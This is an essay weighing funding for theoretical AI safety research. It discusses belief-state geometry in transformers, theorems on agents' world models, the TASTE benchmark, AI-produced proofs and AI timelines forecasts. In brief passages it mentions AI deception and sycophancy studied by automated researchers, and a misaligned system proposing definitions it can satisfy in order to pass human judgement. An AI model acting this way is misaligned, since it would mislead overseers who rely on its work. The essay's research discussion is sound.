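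Cole Wyeth offered a small counterexample. A weighting like the one in Legg and Hutter's measure also defines an ideal way of predicting sequences. Wyeth had predicted that language models would do reasonably well on sequences drawn from this ideal predictor without extra training, and they apparently do, though Wyeth called the evidence very loose.

### A fractal inside a small network

A result in computational mechanics is a stronger counterexample. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) asked what a network must keep track of to predict a sequence as well as possible. They used data from hidden Markov models, simple machines that move between a few internal states and emit a symbol at each move. An observer sees only the symbols.

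One example machine emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who starts watching partway through has to work out where in the cycle the machine is.

| Digits seen | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random digit is next | Chance that the next digit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| 1 | 33% | 0% | 67% | 33% |
| 1, then 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
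| 0, then 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

The forecast for the next digit is the same after "1, then 0" as after "0, then 1". But the digit after that has a 25% chance of being 0 in the first case and is certain to be 0 in the second. An ideal predictor must therefore distinguish the two cases, even if it is trained only to predict the next digit.

Three probabilities that add up to 100% can be plotted as a point in a triangle. For another machine, with three states and three symbols, the points for all possible histories form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. Shai and colleagues predicted that a network trained only to guess the next symbol would contain this pattern.

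They trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on the machine's output. For each sequence they recorded the 64 numbers in the network's final layer, and used linear regression to find the best formula for turning those numbers into the three probabilities. When they plotted the results in the triangle, the fractal appeared.

The researchers ran controls because a formula with 64 inputs might produce a pattern that isn't there. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and a formula fitted to 20% of the data still reproduced it on the other 80%. When they shuffled which probabilities belonged to which sequence, every point landed at the centre of the triangle.

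Another experiment used a process that produces two random digits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. The distances between the network's internal states closely matched the distances between ideal beliefs (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but matched the distances between next-digit forecasts much less well (0.31). The network was keeping information that it did not need for its next guess.

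The prediction was specific and surprising, and Shai and colleagues tested it on a real network, which is what Showell wanted. But if they had found nothing, they could have attributed that to their linear formula and kept the theory. Someone has since built a transformer by hand that solves the third-digit process perfectly without storing its beliefs in a form that a linear formula can read.

The machines in these experiments had only three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, while modern language models have vocabularies of more than 50,000. For real text, a model would have to compress the ideal beliefs because it doesn't have enough internal dimensions to hold them, and nobody could calculate those beliefs to check the result. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network updates its beliefs in the way the theory describes. A follow-up at a hackathon found the same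 patterns in recurrent networks, which have a different design. Reading a model's beliefs might one day help people check its honesty, but none of this work measured what a model is trying to do.

### What a capable agent must know about its world

The second case concerns whether an agent needs an internal model of the world to act intelligently. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that it does not, because the world can serve as its own model. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a general enough agent must have one.

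They assume a world with a finite number of states, in which an agent can get from any state to any other and always sees which state it is in. Each action in a given state has a fixed probability of leading to each possible next state, and they define a world model as a reasonably accurate list of these probabilities. The agent accepts goals made of several steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. It counts as general if, for every goal up to a certain length, it succeeds nearly as often as the best possible agent would.

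To extract the probabilities, they offer the agent a choice between two bets. For example, suppose a robot opens a stiff door 30% of the time. It must try 10 times, and its first move commits it to betting on either "at most 2 successes" or "more than 2". The second has a 62% chance, so an ideal robot chooses it. If the dividing line moves to 3, "at most 3" has a 65% chance, and the robot switches. A switch at 3 implies that the door opens between about 26% and 35% of the time. More attempts narrow the range.

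For a true probability P, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the longest goal the agent can handle and δ is how far it may fall short of the best possible success rate. If P is 50% and the agent does at least 90% as well as the best possible one, the error is at most 10.5 percentage points for goals of up to 51 steps and 5.3 points for goals of up to 201. They also prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action needs no world model at all.

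In a test on a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals however long they were trained, which broke the assumption behind the proof. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

An experiment can't directly refute a theorem of this kind. If the method recovered nonsense from a language model, the proof would still hold, and the conclusion would be that the model isn't general in the required sense. Experiments can show whether the assumptions are close enough to real systems to be useful, though testing on 20 states is a small start. Richens and colleagues also note that an agent whose behaviour reveals a world model doesn't necessarily use one to plan. They hope overseers could use such methods to learn what a highly capable system knows about its environment.

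The good regulator theorem of 1970 is an example of how theory can go wrong. It supposedly established that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues, citing a 2021 discussion by Wentworth, explain that a policy of doing the same thing in every situation could count as a "model" under the theorem's definition. A reviewer who checked only the proof would have missed this fault, because it lay in the definition.

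In 2026, several researchers tried to remove the assumptions, including members of Dovetail Research, where Altair works. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) allowed the agent to act at random and to see only part of its world, and showed that much simpler goals are enough for the proof. The work received funding from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

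A strange consequence of this is that even an agent that sees nothing must know the probabilities to do well. This is because Richens and colleagues state goals in terms of the true state of the world and set no penalty for delay. A blind agent can choose its bet and then wander at random until it succeeds, without ever knowing that it has. Cifuentes notes that if goals referred only to what the agent observes, a blind agent would need no knowledge of the world. So the conclusion depends heavily on what counts as a goal.

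Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, considered the original goals unnatural and replaced them with maximising a single reward. They proved that, if every possible environment is equally likely beforehand, learning the best policy provides exactly n log m bits of information about the environment, where n is the number of states and m the number of actions. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits. Fully describing such an environment takes 1,900 probabilities, so an agent that performs one task perfectly may reveal very little about its environment.

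Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumed only that agents perform well on average, and showed that an agent with a partial view must remember any difference in its history that would change a confident bet. But an agent that thinks an event 60% likely and another that thinks it 90% likely will both bet on it, so an observer must also offer them lotteries with various odds to tell them apart. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must keep distinctions its tasks never test, and safety researchers often care most about untested situations.

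Two related papers appeared in 2026. *World Models in Pieces* examines which parts of a world model can be determined from an agent's behaviour. *Qwen-AgentWorld*, from a team that develops language models, cites the 2025 proof as one reason to train a model that simulates the environments in which AI agents work. Theory therefore reached applied AI research within about a year, but the purpose was to build more capable agents, and the team might well have trained the model without the proof.

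The comparison with string theory fails for both cases. But those cases concern what a system knows, while Soares worries about which aims a system keeps as it becomes more capable. Altair works closer to that question but has no theory ready to test.

### Whether theorists' ideas led to later experiments

David Manheim suggested a looser standard in 2023, when he defended mathematical safety research against the charge that events had overtaken it. He argued that many machine-learning safety projects investigate problems that foundational researchers identified years earlier, and that mathematical work done now could be useful in the same way. When readers asked for examples, he said that much interpretability research responds to worries about future deception by AI systems. He also linked research on goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system pursues the wrong goal in new circumstances,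 to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it.

One reader objected that neither example was mathematical, because people had identified these problems by thinking about them in words, and interpretability is itself machine learning. Manheim replied that this was the kind of work people meant by "mathematical AI research" five to seven years earlier, and that he did not mind if the reader called it foundational conceptual research. This concedes more than he seemed to think, because his examples then support paying people to think carefully about what could go wrong, which they could do without proving theorems.

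Manheim's other example, quantilizers, does contain mathematics. An ordinary optimiser picks the action with the highest score, which is dangerous if the score is flawed. A quantilizer picks at random from, say, the top 1% of the actions a cautious person might take. Any particular action is then at most 100 times as likely as it would be if the person chose, so a disaster the person would cause once in a million attempts would happen at most once in 10,000.

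Even so, it's hard to show that theory caused the later experiments. Experimenters ran into Goodhart's law on their own, as when a robot hand only appeared to grasp its object, and might have studied it without the theory. A funder that wants to reward theory for what it inspires would need written evidence of the influence. Nayebi provides some by naming Wentworth's "selection theorems" as the source of the work's form of argument, but this shows theory influencing other theory rather than experiments.

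Manheim also argued for theory on the grounds that it is among the safety research least likely to make AI more capable. One reader agreed with most of his case but had kept several ideas private for over a year because they came too close to advancing AI capabilities. *Qwen-AgentWorld* suggests that this concern was reasonable.

### How well reviewers judge proposals

With so few tests available, funders rely on expert opinion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) measured how closely AI models can match it. Across 92 pairs of safety proposals, the best model agreed with the experts about which was better 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

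Guessing would have matched the experts on about 46 of the 92 pairs. The best model matched them on about 55, and a typical human would match them on about 71. With so few pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is roughly 10 percentage points either way, so it may have done barely better than guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

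This implies that grant panels shouldn't let a model make the choice yet, even when they are short of time. If three reviewers each agree with the experts at the human rate of 77% and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote will agree 87% of the time, so the two extra opinions are worthwhile. Three reviewers at 60% would reach only 65%, and three copies of one model would probably gain even less because they would make the same mistakes.

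*TASTE* does not show that the experts are right, because its labels record only their preferences and nobody yet knows which projects would have made AI safer. If Wentworth is right that most of the field is streetlighting, a model with a perfect score would have learned to do it too. The test also covered safety proposals in general, so it doesn't show whether people judge theory less well than experiments, as Open Philanthropy feared its own staff did. Someone could find out by asking theorists from several schools to label pairs of theory proposals. The labels might conflict a lot, since theorists agree so little on which problems are hard.

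### Cheap proofs and hard definitions

AI systems have become extremely good at another part of the work, proving theorems. Live Science reported that in September 2026 about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November, Andreas Maier described another proof by the company's AI, which showed that the number of steps needed to multiply two large n-by-n matrices grows as n to the power 9/4, where many researchers had expected 2. Computers have checked these results, which leaves much less for a human referee to do.

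In both cases, mathematicians had long agreed on what the question meant. The closest to an exception is OpenAI's October proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The AI system had to construct the object, but people had already written down the conditions it must satisfy, and theorists of agency have no such list.

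How much faster proofs speed up a theorist's work depends on the share of time the theorist spends on proofs. If that share is 80%, cutting proof time to zero makes the work five times as fast. If it is 30%, the work becomes only about 1.4 times as fast. Altair expects much of the effort that comes before any theorem to be discarded, so the 30% case is probably closer for agent foundations.

Proofs can help with definitions indirectly, though. Cifuentes learned something about a definition of goals by proving that it required a blind agent to know its world. A theorist could take 50 candidate definitions of a goal, ask an AI system for the strangest consequence of each, and drop the definitions whose consequences are absurd. An AI system might have found the flaw in the good regulator theorem in an afternoon. This would give theorists a feedback loop of sorts, and Resolution's founders are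 partly betting on that.

It would not tell them which of the surviving definitions fits real AI systems. Even the term "world model" now has several meanings. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists predictive models, video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together. A proof about one of these may not apply to the others, and noticing this requires enough knowledge of both the mathematics and the systems.

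Automation has gone further on problems where results can be scored. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents at Anthropic had reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

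Automated experiments could shift the field further towards measurable problems. In Wentworth's story, Bob might now get a visible result in a week, while Alice would still be stuck. A funder could also spend almost any amount on computing power for these experiments, which takes far less staff time than finding another researcher like Alice.

The tilt isn't necessarily justified. Suppose automation made every dollar spent on experiments ten times as productive. Under the logarithmic rule described earlier, experiments would achieve more in total, but the next doubling of their budget would add no more than before, and the best split between experiments and theory would not change. There is also a case for moving people away from experiments, because once AI agents can run them, human researchers are more useful on the work agents do badly, which seems to include choosing what to study. The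 employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected roughly this.

### The forecasts

All this assumes that theorists have some time left. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, moved its forecasts much earlier. All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down a great deal. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

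If they are right, a newcomer who starts learning agent foundations today will probably not finish training in time, and Altair's few more years may be too long. MIRI's leaders gave up on their theory team for a similar reason. If a five-year project has a 25% chance of finishing before such AI arrives and a one-year project is certain to finish in time, the five-year project must be worth four times as much when finished to justify the same grant. Its odds would improve if governments slowed AI development or if AI arrived later than forecast.

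Theorists could also prepare work for AI systems to continue. They might write down precise candidate definitions, known counterexamples and the conditions that a good theory of agency must meet, which would give automated mathematicians a target like the Yang–Mills conditions. This could take months, and it would be useful even if the theorists proved no more theorems themselves.

It is hard to decide whether to trust a theory developed by AI. An AI system better than any human at everything would presumably also be better at choosing definitions. But the theory is supposed to help people decide whether such a system shares their aims, and a misaligned system might propose definitions that it can satisfy. People would still have to judge the proposals. The *TASTE* scores suggest that current models would be little help with that, although 92 pairs are weak evidence of what models will be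 able to do in a year.

The AI Futures Project's forecast has moved a long way, and its main new evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. Before the update, even the author who expected the earliest arrival gave only a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best researchers would arrive before 2029. A funder who believes the new dates could reasonably put most of its theory money into projects that finish within a year, and keep paying a few people whose work needs longer in case the dates move back.
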